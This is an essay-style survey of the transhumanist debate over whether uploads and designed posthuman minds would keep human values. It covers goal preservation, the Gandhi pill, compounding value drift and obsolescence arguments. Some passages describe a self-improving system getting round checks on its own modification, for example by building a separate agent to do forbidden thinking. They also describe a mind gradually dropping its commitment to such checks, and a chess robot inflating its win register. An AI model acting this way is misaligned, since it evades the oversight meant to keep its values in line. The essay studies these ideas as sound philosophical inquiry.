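# Would Posthumans Keep Human Ideas and Values?

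## What keeping human ideas and values would mean

Posthumans are hypothetical beings, descended from humans or built by them, whose basic capacities would far exceed those of anyone alive today. People who expect such beings to arrive have argued since the late 1980s about what would happen to human ideas and values. Three claims recur in this debate.

The preservation claim is that posthumans would keep human values. Glen Finney (1999) distinguished *Homo sapiens* from humanity in *Re: Posthumans in Nature*, a message to the mailing list of the Extropians, an early group of human enhancement enthusiasts. He wrote that the species might disappear while humanity survived in a recognisable form. He was agreeing with another member, Hal, who cared more about descendants carrying on human culture than the human genetic code. Finney thought only that preservation could happen, and he suspected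 that some of humanity's worse traits would survive too.

The obsolescence claim is that posthumans would have no use for human values, and would either drop them or lose out to rivals who had. John Marlow (2001), in *Re: Mainstreaming*, warned the same list that people who became posthuman might find the values that had led them there "meaningless, even incomprehensible". Marlow admitted that the worry might be baseless, and complained mainly that nobody else seemed to consider it. Paul Fernhout (2008), in *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, an essay written in about 1992 and put online much later, gave a reason: intelligent machines would not think or feel like humans, if only because they would face different problems in staying alive.

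The recovery claim is that posthumans could take whatever was worth having from human books and brains, so little would have to be lost even if humans were gone.

Someone can hold more than one of these views, because preservation and obsolescence are predictions about what posthumans would want, while recovery concerns what they could find out. One person might expect posthumans to have access to the whole human library but no interest in living by anything in it. Another might expect human values to pass from parents to children to uploads in the ordinary way, while most of the books and nearly all of the brains decay unread.

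Even preservation and obsolescence conflict only if they concern the same value, the same posthumans and the same date. Posthumans might keep curiosity but lose jealousy. One lineage could keep a value that another drops, or keep it for a thousand years and then drop it. The obsolescence claim also needs a further premise to show that posthumans would drop useless values, since people keep plenty of useless things. The recovery claim depends heavily on who decides what is "worth having". Humans would choose to save different things from those posthumans would choose to recover, and if posthumans do all the choosing, the claim risks being true whatever happens.

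### Where the dispute came from

The modern argument goes back to *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world in which the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted on organism.earth). He did not regard this as a disaster. He told *Wired* in 1995 that the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents (interview archived by Elon University).

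Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in the same year that *Mind Children* appeared. According to Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, they founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and its mailing list introduced many people to transhumanism, the movement to improve human capacities through technology. Moravec gave the keynote at the institute's first conference in 1994 (IEET, *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*). Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), published in *Extropy*, raised the possibility that cheap copying of minds would again subject human values to Darwinian evolution. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce started the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the subject academically respectable.

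The idea has since spread well beyond mailing lists. Webb Wright's *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (2026) traces it from Moravec to today's technology executives. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner where, according to one guest, the host congratulated those present on belonging to the last generation that would need to reproduce biologically.

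### Who counts as posthuman

Authors have used "posthuman" in very different senses, and Bostrom (2008) suspected that the word did more to confuse than to clarify. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* still defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a "general central capacity" far above the most that any current human could reach without new technology.

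Bostrom lists three general central capacities:

- Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive, in mind as well as body.
- Cognition takes in memory, reasoning and attention, and also special faculties such as understanding and appreciating music, humour, stories or mathematics.
- Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond to people and events with fitting feeling.

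A being needs only one greatly enhanced capacity to count as posthuman. A woman who stayed vigorous to the age of 500 but was otherwise like her neighbours would count, and so would an enormously powerful reasoner with no sense of humour. The definition doesn't depend on what a posthuman wants. If it required or excluded human values, it would decide in advance whether posthumans keep them.

In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) writes that posthumans might be wholly synthetic artificial intelligences, enhanced uploads, or biological humans profoundly changed by many small alterations. The word covers all of them here. It does not imply that ordinary humans have disappeared, a misreading Bostrom warns against.

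The philosopher David Roden (2011), in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, stretches the term "descendant" to include artificial intelligences because he treats humans, their tools and their culture as a single composite system. Anything copied or produced from part of that system is a "wide descendant" of humans, and so is anything copied or produced from a wide descendant. A machine designed by a machine designed by a machine therefore still qualifies. Roden also prefers the term "alteration" to "enhancement", because posthumans might lack some human capacities as well as have new ones. For example, a technology might replace language with a non-linguistic form of communication, leaving language vestigial. Beings altered in this way could still be posthuman under Bostrom's definition, provided that at least one of their central capacities had risen far enough.

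An upload is a mind run on a computer from a detailed scan of a human brain. Nobody has made one. In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) describes how the operation might go.

The patient is fully conscious, with the skull numbed. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and detect the pulses passing among the neurons. Using these measurements and general knowledge of how human brains are laid out, the surgeon writes a program that imitates the layer, runs it on a computer, and adjusts it until its signals match those of the living tissue almost perfectly. The patient can then test the program by holding down a button, which makes electrodes feed the program's output into the rest of the brain in place of the tissue's own. If the program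 is right, the patient feels no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the cells that are no longer needed, and starts on the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and the body dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the simulation opens its eyes in a new body of the patient's choosing.

Bostrom's history of the movement describes a less dramatic procedure: scan the brain, perhaps slice by slice under a microscope, reconstruct its network of neurons, add computational models of each type of neuron, and run the result on a powerful computer. Philosophers disagree about whether this would produce the same person. The *FAQ* reports a widely accepted view that a person survives if certain patterns persist, including memories, values and emotional dispositions, and if earlier stages of the person help to cause the later ones.

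Whether an upload would keep a person's values is a narrower question than whether it would be the same person. A successful transfer would preserve the patient's values at first, along with the rest of the patient's mind, whether or not the patient had survived. The upload might already be posthuman by Bostrom's definition, through healthspan alone, since it would not age and could keep backup copies. Its values might change once it began to speed itself up and edit itself, and Moravec expected large changes of personality.

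### Ideas, values and what the values are for

An idea is something a person can state, use or retell, such as a theorem, a technique for grafting fruit trees or a story. A value is something a person wants or thinks is worth wanting, and it shows in what the person chooses. People can share one without the other. A gunner and a pacifist, for example, can agree on every theorem about the flight of a shell. Posthumans might likewise keep all of human mathematics but none of the purposes for which humans developed it, or keep human kindness but forget the parables that humans used to teach it.

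Values can also be final or instrumental. An agent wants a final value for its own sake and an instrumental value because it serves another aim. Money is the usual example of an instrumental value. Bostrom's 2008 essay makes the related point that money and health are both good for people to have, but that neither improves every life. Money can get its owner robbed and murdered, and a short illness might have helped a healthy novelist turn a mediocre book into a masterpiece. The *FAQ* lists health, clear thinking and emotional well-being among the things most people value for their own sake, and contrasts them with traits like height, whose benefits come mostly at the expense of competitors. Health can be both a final and an instrumental value, because people want to be well for the pleasure of it and so that they can earn a living.

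One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the agent would still want the thing if it no longer served any other goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) applied something like this test to himself in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, part of an exchange with Bostrom on the Extropians' list. He was then working to bring about a Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than human ones would begin to transform the world very fast. He wrote that he would not try to bring it about if he thought doing so was wrong. Doing what is right therefore ranked above the Singularity, so the Singularity could not be his fundamental goal.

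The test is difficult to apply. Bostrom had objected that "do what is right" comes close to being empty, and that people can be mistaken about which of their values are fundamental. Yudkowsky doubted that any part of the human mind both never changes and takes the highest priority in choosing goals. He asked Bostrom to name his own fundamental values and the age at which he had discovered them. This is a fair question for anyone who predicts that posthumans will keep "our" final values, because few people could list theirs with much confidence.

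Bostrom's 2008 essay describes a person who becomes posthuman by stages. Early on, the person stops watching four hours of television a day and instead plays the saxophone in a jazz band and works on a first novel. Weekends in the pub, talking football with old friends, are replaced by new friends and a campaign for political prisoners. At 170 the same person plays games and invents art forms that no unenhanced human could follow, and is still always ready to feel with those who suffer. Compassion survives because Bostrom wrote the story that way. It is harder to judge whether giving up the pub meant losing a value. If the pub was a means to good company, the person has found a better means and lost nothing. If the person wanted those friends and that talk for their own sake, a final value has been lost, even though the life as a whole may well have improved.

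### Record, understanding and adoption

Even if everyone agreed on which values were final, it would still be unclear what "keeping" one meant. Posthumans could have a *record* of a value, which is a stored description of it. They could have an *understanding* of it, which is the ability to predict and explain what people who hold it will do. Or they could *adopt* it, which means being motivated by it.

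Ideas can be adopted, recorded or understood, and the religion of ancient Mesopotamia has been all three. Babylonian scribes wrote its hymns, prayers and omens on clay tablets. The last people who could read the script died roughly two thousand years ago, and nobody understood the tablets again until scholars deciphered them in the nineteenth century. A specialist today can say which god a frightened Babylonian would have turned to, what the offering would have been, and why a misshapen sheep's liver could alarm a king, but would feel no dread on seeing such a liver. The specialist may understand the religion very well, perhaps better in some respects than its worshippers did, without adopting it.

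People can adopt a value without relying on any record of it and with very little understanding. Most people who prayed in Babylon could not read, and many could not have explained the doctrine behind the rites, but a child there could still adopt a parent's awe of the gods.

Bostrom's history retells the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, which comes from the same tablets. A king sets out to find immortality, brings up a life-giving herb from the bottom of the sea, and loses it to a snake before he can eat it. The cult has died out, but many people who have never heard of Gilgamesh still want immortality, so the survival of that wish owes little to the tablets. Anyone who counts which human values have survived must first decide how finely to divide them, and whether a desire that arises anew counts as the old one being kept.

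The preservation claim is that posthumans would adopt human ideas and values, and the strong form of the obsolescence claim is that they would not. Even a complete archive of human work would not make the first claim true or the second false. The recovery claim is mainly about record and understanding, and it bears on adoption only with an extra premise about what posthumans do with what they come to understand. Two people can therefore imagine the same future, in which posthumans have catalogued every human book and live by none of them, and disagree about whether human values survived only because they mean different things by "survived".

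Unlike a book, a recorded mind can be run. Moravec imagined copying an uploaded mind onto something like magnetic tape and, if its machine had an accident, reading the tape into a blank computer. While stored, the tape is only a record of what its owner cared about. Once someone runs it, those values again motivate a mind, even if whoever runs it shares none of them.

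## Whether uploaded or designed descendants would keep human values

The usual argument that posthumans would keep human values turns on how a mind decides whether to change itself. For an upload it goes like this:

1. An upload starts with the values of the person whose brain supplied the scan.
2. When it considers a change to its own mind, it works out what the change would lead to and judges the result by the values it has now.
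3. By those values, a future in which it wants something else will nearly always look worse, because it will then have stopped working for what it wants now.
4. It will therefore refuse changes to its final values and take care to avoid accidental ones. This tendency is goal preservation.
5. So its final values will stay human, however much the rest of it changes.

The argument for a designed machine differs only in its starting assumption. The machine begins with whatever values its makers give it, and the assumption is that these are human values.

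### What the descendants start with

An upload would be fairly likely to start with the original person's values, provided that the copying is as exact as Moravec imagined. The patient tests the program by holding down a button for a few seconds, but this could miss small changes in values. Someone would notice a missing colour at once, but might take months to notice caring slightly less about a sister. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, treats inheritance from a human template as one way of predicting what a very intelligent machine would want, but warns that the values could "easily become corrupted" during the upload or during later operation and enhancement.

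Designed machines are a harder case. In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 *Wired* interview with him, Moravec called robots "a continuation of us". He was optimistic partly because he expected robots to learn everything they knew from people, so that "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours". Platt himself adds that the machines would develop from human programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA, and should therefore keep many human priorities and values even after becoming cleverer than people.

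Moravec's remark about imitation describes robots that people still control. He then imagined companies moving their research into space and going out of business, leaving behind unsupervised machines that he called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The comparison with DNA is weak evidence that these machines would keep human values, because a machine that can rewrite itself can delete its first program, whereas a child's genes keep working in its cells throughout its life. Moravec also thought the machines would be interested in humans, much as humans are interested in the origins of life, but they could study humans without adopting human values.

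It is also unclear which values the makers would choose to put in. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, expected voters to have few qualms about keeping intelligent machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build a robot to enjoy the role. He proposed giving the machines that ran companies an inner code of law, perhaps the whole of corporate law, so that they would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". Hardly any human feels this way about corporate law, but people who build servants give them the values they want in a servant, which are rather different from their own.

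Makers who wanted to pass on their own values might fail. Bostrom thinks that a machine whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay would be easier to build than one with human-like values and dispositions. If the makers got the values wrong, goal preservation would make matters worse, because the machine would protect the wrong values just as strongly as the right ones.

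### Why a mind would guard its values

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions, which assign higher numbers to the outcomes they prefer, from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a short conference summary of the paper, he explained that a system would benefit from becoming faster or better at learning for the rest of its existence, but even a slight change to its goals would last just as long and could spoil everything it does afterwards, by its present standards. Such a system would therefore study itself in detail before changing anything. It would also want to state its goals clearly, because later versions will make their own changes and will need definite goals to follow.

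Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or an arsonist's suggestion, gives it the goal of burning them. This is worse for the original goal than indifference, because the agent now uses all its old abilities to destroy books.

*Preference stability*, on the discussion site LessWrong, sets out the usual human example, a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he does not want people to die and expects that he would commit murder after taking it. He might be content with his murders afterwards, but this gives him no reason to take the pill, because he hates murder when he makes the choice. The refusal does not depend on Gandhi being good. A machine that cared only about the number of paperclips would, for the same reason, reject a change that made it stop wanting to produce them.

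Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to preserve its goals "goal-content integrity". He limits it to final values, since agents drop instrumental ones whenever they find a better means. He also suggests that software minds might care more about keeping their goals than about staying alive in the ordinary sense. Minds that can copy themselves, swap memories and download skills may come to resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. The best way to track an individual over time might then be by its final values. On this view, an upload could regard a successor as itself if they shared the same aims, even if their memories differed.

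Both authors allow exceptions. If part of a utility function takes a lot of resources to store and will probably never make a difference, the agent has a reason to delete it. Posthumans who never died might, for example, discard the wish to treat corpses with respect. An agent can also gain by adopting a new final value that others can inspect. A sincere desire to keep promises makes it a better trading partner, and a sincere desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, makes it dangerous to attack. An agent may also change its goals to please others who have preferences about them, or because it has wishes about its own wishes, as when a person wants to become more compassionate.

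The exceptions that Omohundro treated as odd cases might be fairly common among uploads. Uploads could perhaps let one another inspect their programs, would deal with one another often, and would need to store all their memories. People also commonly wish they wanted different things, and uploads might too.

### Becoming posthuman for human reasons

Bostrom argued in his 2008 essay that people have good reasons to change a great deal, even though goal preservation might seem to favor changing as little as possible. He claims that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive, and he defends this by appeal to things they already care about. They spend heavily on health and education, and many try to control their tempers or overcome their fears. People with unusual musical or mathematical gifts seem, if anything, keener than others to improve them, which suggests that the desire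 to improve persists even at the top of the human range. He calls his position a "conservative extension" of traditional ethics. He also grants that his argument is not a proof, since even the people best placed to judge are not perfectly rational and don't fully know what posthuman life would be like.

This is a claim about what could be good, and it leaves open what posthumans would actually want. Bostrom says plainly that some posthuman lives would be wretched. He thinks the case for saying that a person survives the transformation is strongest under these conditions:

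- The changes add or improve capacities without sacrificing old ones.
- They happen gradually, over a long time.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- The new capacities leave room to exercise the old ones from time to time.
- The person keeps their old memories and many of their basic desires and dispositions.
- They keep many of their relationships.
- The change fits the story they tell about their own life.

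Keeping many of one's basic desires would thus help make the transformation go well, but Bostrom doesn't argue that people would keep them automatically.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, up to about the best that humans can now achieve, but rejects anything far beyond that. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford 2021) describes and criticises the case he made in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). Agar argues partly from what he calls species relativism, the view that experiences and ways of living that members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another. On this view, radical enhancement might serve some human values, such as long life and intelligence, at the expense of others.

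Agar also worries about transformative change, meaning change that alters how people evaluate their own experiences, beliefs and achievements. Someone who made a terrible decision by their old values might be delighted with it afterwards, because the decision supplied them with new values. If so, the happiness of posthumans would not show that humans had been right to become them. (Hanson disagrees with Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares about whether changes of this kind are losses at all.)

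Bostrom's essay, which predates both of Agar's books, answers a similar worry, that a good human life may make sense only within a human way of life. If so, becoming posthuman would no more benefit a person than becoming a rhododendron would benefit a clover. Bostrom replies that a clover "needs" water only in the sense that a clock "needs" winding. People have interests in a fuller sense, which depend partly on what they are interested in, and a person can be interested in becoming something else. He concedes that particular people may have commitments that rule it out. His example is a Mr Bloggs, who is devoted to his wife, whose dearest wish is that he not become posthuman.

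Another objection is that a mind far above Mozart's might find music like his boring. Bostrom answers that people who have learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs, and that if some simple things lost their appeal, posthumans could create new cultural works to make up for them. He also compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Adults have lost some childhood abilities and have very different minds from children, but people don't generally think it is bad for a child to grow up.

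The reply about new cultural riches may show that posthuman life would be good, but the old riches would still be lost. The comparison with growing up is better, though adults judge growing up by the values it gave them, which is the situation that worries Agar. Blackford helps to address this weakness by observing that children generally want to become adults, even when they dimly sense that their priorities will change, so growing up is good by a standard the child already holds. He doubts that there is any rich set of universal human values, or that remaining human is one of them, and he thinks most people value some openness to changes in their own values.

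Unlike children, who can look at adults, the first posthumans would have no examples to look at. Blackford therefore compares radical enhancement to a risky adventure and recommends approaching it through moderate enhancement, taking stock regularly. His point about openness strengthens Bostrom's case but weakens the argument from goal preservation, because a person who is open to acquiring new values will not refuse every value-changing pill.

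### Moravec's series of small changes

Moravec gives the most detailed account of how an upload might stop being human without ever deciding to. It begins in *After Life* with a patient newly installed in a computer, who turns a control marked "speed" from slow to fast and now thinks a thousand times faster. The upload has time to solve the equations of motion for a dropped object before deciding whether to catch it. With an ordinary attention span this would be unbearably dull, so the upload slows the onset of boredom. Its thoughts then become so involved that it needs more short-term memory, and it also needs more long-term memory because a month now holds about a century of experience.

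The upload can also make copies of itself, which have separate experiences and later merge their memories. Different people can merge memories too, so uploads come to share recollections, skills, attitudes and personalities. Nobody can carry all of civilisation's knowledge at once, and other people's talents will often be better than one's own. Moravec thinks the incentive to replace one's own talents with theirs will be "overwhelming", and in the long run most of the upload's memories are of things that happened to other people.

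Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, takes the process further. Uploads now live in a vast computer network beside artificial intelligences that never had bodies, and everyone has to earn the memory and computing time they use. The upload still has a simulated body, because a human mind without one would not stay sane. Moravec points out that people in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. But the simulation uses a lot of computing resources and makes the upload slow, like a deep-sea diver plodding among dolphins. So the upload replaces its simulated body, and the parts of its mind that interpret the senses, with a simpler program that gives roughly the same experience. It still perceives places, smells and faces, but only in the detail it would have noticed anyway.

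The artificial intelligences are still more efficient. The upload buys some of their programs to replace its innermost mental processes, then buys more. The resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

Economic pressure drives these later changes. The earlier ones could happen without it, because even an upload with no competitors would still want more patience and a better memory.

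The upload wants to be patient, well informed, skilful and cheap to run. It never takes anything like the pill that would make Gandhi want to kill, but several of the changes it makes still affect its values. Moravec describes boredom as a mechanism that keeps people from wasting time on profitless activity, so boredom helps them judge what is worth doing. An upload that felt too little boredom might spend a thousand years studying the history of buttons. Attitudes also come with skills, so someone who takes on a great surgeon's dexterity may acquire the surgeon's detachment. The desires for food, warmth and touch presumably depend on having a body or the illusion of one. New "innermost mental processes" could change almost any of the upload's values.

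The series meets some of Bostrom's conditions, since it is gradual and the upload chooses every step. It fails others because the upload gives up old capacities, replaces its memories with other people's and may not keep its basic desires. Gradual, voluntary change therefore does not guarantee preservation.

But "no longer human" describes how the final mind thinks, and a mind that thinks unlike any human could still be kind. Moravec seems to expect something similar in his 1994 paper, where he imagines people who give up their legal standing as humans, leave Earth and rebuild themselves as they please. These "ex-humans" would probably remain decent, he writes, for "why choose to become a psychopath?" Decency would also be in their interest, because minds that could remember billions of acquaintances would know who had cheated whom. And a design can outlast its materials. Radios kept the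 same circuit plan when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and bridges kept the arch when iron replaced stone.

Moravec's question about the psychopath is the Gandhi argument again. It gives a good reason to refuse a pill that turns people into murderers, but it works less well against a long series of improvements whose final result nobody chose. The same paper also describes people changing their desires on purpose. Moravec suggests that voters might let an emigrant leave a copy behind, "psychologically modified to prefer staying", while a bolder version goes into space. The original might judge, by its present values, that the best outcome is two contented people who want different things.

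### How small losses compound

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, another essay on LessWrong, describes how Gandhi could lose his values gradually. He refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, but is then offered $1 million to take one that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%. This looks like a good bargain, since he would still be very unlikely to kill anybody and the money could do a lot of good. But someone can then make the same offer again, to a Gandhi who is already slightly less reluctant to murder.

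If each revision of a mind keeps a fraction *r* of what mattered to the previous version, then after *n* revisions the mind keeps *r*ⁿ of what mattered to the original.

| Kept at each revision | Left after 10 revisions | Left after 100 | Left after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An upload that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain and revised itself once per year of its own experience would go through a thousand revisions in one calendar year.

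This simple calculation treats "what mattered" as a single quantity and assumes that each revision removes the same share of it and that nothing lost is ever recovered. Real losses would be less regular. A hundred revisions might alter the same few trivial habits and leave compassion untouched, or the hundredth might remove compassion after ninety-nine harmless ones.

Goal preservation does not rule out this sort of decline, because a mind guards its values only to promote them. It should give up a little of what it wants if doing so will get it much more of the rest. Suppose a revision reduces the mind's devotion to its present aims by 1% but makes the mind 5% more effective. By its present values, the result scores 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, which is 4% better than refusing. The next version faces a similar choice and accepts for the same reason.

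After 100 such revisions, the mind is about 131 times as effective as the original and devotes 37% of its effort to the original's aims. Those aims therefore receive about 48 times as much effective effort as they did at the start. This is a large gain if the original wanted to cure diseases, but not if it wanted to be faithful to its husband, because a 37% commitment to fidelity is not enough, however effective the mind becomes.

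An upload can stop the loss from compounding by comparing each revision with the original, using the backup copy that Moravec imagined storing on tape. A carpenter cutting a hundred shelves to the same length does this when she measures each one against the first, so that small errors don't add up. If the upload requires every version to keep 99% of the original, it never falls below 99%, even after a million revisions. If it only requires each version to keep 99% of the one before, it may be left with 37% after a hundred revisions.

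The check forbids revisions that would exceed a total allowance. If the allowance is 1% and each revision uses up 0.1%, an upload can make about ten. After that, it must refuse any revision that would use more of the allowance, or undo some earlier ones. Blackford's stocktakes would not limit total change in this way if the people taking stock judged each step by the values they held at the time, because they would be comparing each step with the last. However, Blackford wants the stocktakes mainly for safety and does not want to fix present values forever.

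Checking against the original also requires someone to read its values correctly. The obvious method is to run the stored copy and ask it. But the copy has only human intelligence, and would have to judge the plans of a mind it could not follow. If the later mind explained the plans, the copy would depend on that mind's honesty and choice of words. If the later mind instead studied the copy to decide what the original had wanted, it would be using judgement that might already have changed.

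The upload must also keep caring about the check's result. Respect for the original is one of its values, so revisions can weaken that too. If each revision weakened it a little, the upload might eventually raise the permitted loss from 1% to 2%, and later stop checking. Making the check impossible to edit would not obviously help. Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to self-modification as a problem to solve if the modification served its goals. It might, for instance, build a separate agent to do the forbidden thinking. The check is most secure when it is least needed, because an upload with its original values intact would have good reason to leave it alone.

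Moravec proposed something like a fixed reference in 1994. He thought self-modifying minds might divide themselves into a detailed design, which they changed often, and a "constitution" of general principles, which they deliberately left unquestioned and rarely altered. But he expected minds to amend their constitutions occasionally, by accident or after long study, or to borrow parts of one another's, and the more successful versions to spread gradually. Such a constitution would slow the losses without stopping them. If a mind amended its constitution once for every hundred changes of design, and each amendment removed 1% of what remained of the original principles, about 37% of them would be left after 10,000 changes of design.

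### Whether human values are definite enough to guard

Omohundro's argument applies most clearly to an agent with precisely defined goals. He expected self-improving systems to become such agents, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, wasting time and petrol. Omohundro thought a system would avoid this waste by clarifying its goals and writing them down as a utility function before it began to modify itself.

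A human upload that tried to turn its values into a utility function would have to settle questions it had left open. Take someone who values both honesty and loyalty. She has sometimes told an awkward truth about a friend and sometimes kept quiet, and she has never decided how to weigh one value against the other. A utility function would have to specify the weights. Two copies of her might do the exercise on different days, reach different answers, and each defend its own from then on as what she had always wanted. Writing the function could then change her values more than anything else did, and checking it against the stored original would not help, because the original had no settled view. She could also leave her values unsettled. Bostrom points out that being open to exploitation does little harm to an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it. But she would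 then have a less definite standard for refusing changes.

It is often unclear whether people value a thing itself or the feeling it gives them. Omohundro compares two ways of building a chess-playing robot. A robot built to maximize the number of wins recorded in an internal register can stop playing and simply raise the number, but one built to win actual games has no reason to do so. Uploads would face the same choice about much of what people care about. An upload who wanted friends would have to find some, while one who wanted the feeling of having friends could easily install it. Many people could not say which they want, because nobody has ever been able to get the feeling so easily without the friends.

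Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Sometimes only their beliefs about their values change, but people also sometimes knowingly change the values themselves. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. For an agent strictly committed to preserving its goals, this would be much like taking a pill that changes them. Bostrom suggests that such people may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent and accept the new values as part of it. Either explanation could be right, and the parents might not know which.

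Gandhi could still refuse the murder pill without a utility function, because he knew that he didn't want people killed and knew what the pill would do. The preservation argument is strongest for values like this one, which people hold firmly and consciously, and for threats that arrive all at once. It doesn't require everyone to agree on much. Even Blackford, who doubts that humans share many values, grants that people throughout history have cared about their own society's survival, loved their kin and felt some sympathy for outsiders. Uploads might well refuse to give up these values for a very long time. They would find it harder to protect values they held without noticing. For example, an upload that began running faster could immediately lose its liking for idle company and its feeling that an afternoon is a decent length of time.

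## In what sense human values could become useless

People who expect posthumans to drop human values often say that such beings would have no use for them. "No use" could mean any of three things:

- The value no longer helps those who hold it to survive or reproduce.
- It no longer serves the holder's other aims.
- It is not worth having.

We can't tell what a value is worth just from whether it helps people survive. A widow's devotion to her dead husband will not help her live longer or have children, and it may get in the way of most of her other plans, but many people would still think it worth having. A taste for raiding the neighbours is not worth having, even though it has made some peoples rich and numerous.

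Moravec took roughly this step in an excerpt from his 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University. He said evolution had fitted people to live in villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, hunting and finding their food, but they now live among millions of strangers and do unnatural jobs, "like animals who have been forced to learn circus tricks". His remedy was for people to change themselves, or to build robot children suited to the new conditions. But a bad fit between people and their cities could equally be a reason to change the cities. Moravec's remedy is right only if it is good to suit one's circumstances, whatever they are.

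Someone could also argue from survival to worth by claiming that a value loses its authority once people learn why they have it. The philosophers Sterelny and Fraser accept a similar argument about religion. If people believe in gods because shared belief helps them cooperate, they would believe whether or not any gods existed, so the explanation undermines the belief. But Sterelny and Fraser call religion a poor model of moral thinking, and it is an even poorer model of wanting something, because a want isn't true or false the way a belief in Apollo is. A mother who wants her son to be happy has not made a mistake, even if she wants it only because the same wish helped her ancestors leave descendants.

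Whether a value is useful to someone depends on their other aims, and people are often unsure what those are. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation about this between Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Grace suggested that instrumental values change a lot, while a core of others, such as experiencing happiness, has changed much less. Hanson replied that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with people today, and that people don't know whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse. If he is right, people cannot say with much confidence which of their values they would give up once those values stopped being useful. A final value does not need to serve anything else, so it makes sense to ask what friends are for if someone wants them as business contacts, but not if someone simply wants friends.

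### Values as answers to human conditions

A better argument for obsolescence starts from the conditions in which human values arose:

1. Human values arose because they helped people live and raise children under particular conditions: short lives, one fragile body each, scarce food, and small groups whose members knew one another.
2. Posthumans would not live under those conditions. They could keep backups, change bodies, copy themselves and deal with billions of others.
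3. Values that helped under the old conditions would help under the new ones only by luck, and might do harm.
4. Minds that saw this and could edit themselves would replace such values with better ones, and anyone designing a new mind would leave them out.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives an account of how values arise that supports the first premise. When an animal spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter, its sense of taste substitutes for natural selection, which would otherwise weed out the habit of eating such berries by killing the animals that had it. Heylighen regards an organism's instinctive values as a large collection of such substitutes, which together represent what it must do to survive and reproduce. The substitutes sometimes fail, as when a sweet fruit turns out to be poisonous. A species that moved somewhere with many sweet poisons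 would be harmed by its taste for sweetness, and posthumans might be harmed in the same way by many human values at once.

The fourth step is weaker, because it does not say by what standard the new values would be better. An upload that guarded its goals would not think it an improvement to stop loving its daughter, even if it learned that parental love no longer helped anyone survive. It would have a reason to discard only the values it held as means. The step is more plausible for minds designed from scratch, but their makers might put in the values they cherished and not the most useful ones. (Rivals without useless values might also outcompete minds that had them, which is a different argument.)

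Heylighen also describes values spreading without the conditions that produced them. Today's language models have no bodies to maintain and cannot go hungry, yet they absorb human values from their training text and imitate human value judgements very well. He calls these values "acquired preferences" and thinks they lack the persistence and force that values have in a living body. So posthumans might acquire human values they had no need of, but those values might not influence them much.

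In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) see "no reasonable logic" by which a superintelligent AI "should and would" keep the values that humans now hold. They expect it to be able and willing to improve on human-centred values, because humans might no longer be alone at the top of the hierarchy of intelligence. They therefore want humans and superintelligent AI to work out shared values together, and expect human values to change in the process.

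The words "should and would" combine a moral judgement with a prediction. The prediction is less drastic than it sounds. Zeng and colleagues expect superintelligent machines to ask for privacy, dignity, respect and a right to exist, all of which people already want for themselves. The principles they propose for the machines include empathy and altruism, and they hope a superintelligence will learn morality from human societies while discarding human bias and selfishness. They mainly expect the assumption that only humans matter to become outdated. A superintelligence could give up that assumption and still hold many conventional human values, much as opponents of slavery extended the value of freedom to more people without replacing it.

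### Forager and farmer values

Human values have already been through at least one great change of conditions. Hanson's account of it in *Forage vs Farm Future* (2010) starts with foragers, whose attitudes suited life in small wandering bands. Farming, which began about ten thousand years ago, required behaviour that did not come naturally, so farming societies used religion, honour, politeness and strong pressure to conform to bring it about. Industry then made people rich enough to resist this pressure, and they have been drifting back towards forager attitudes ever since.

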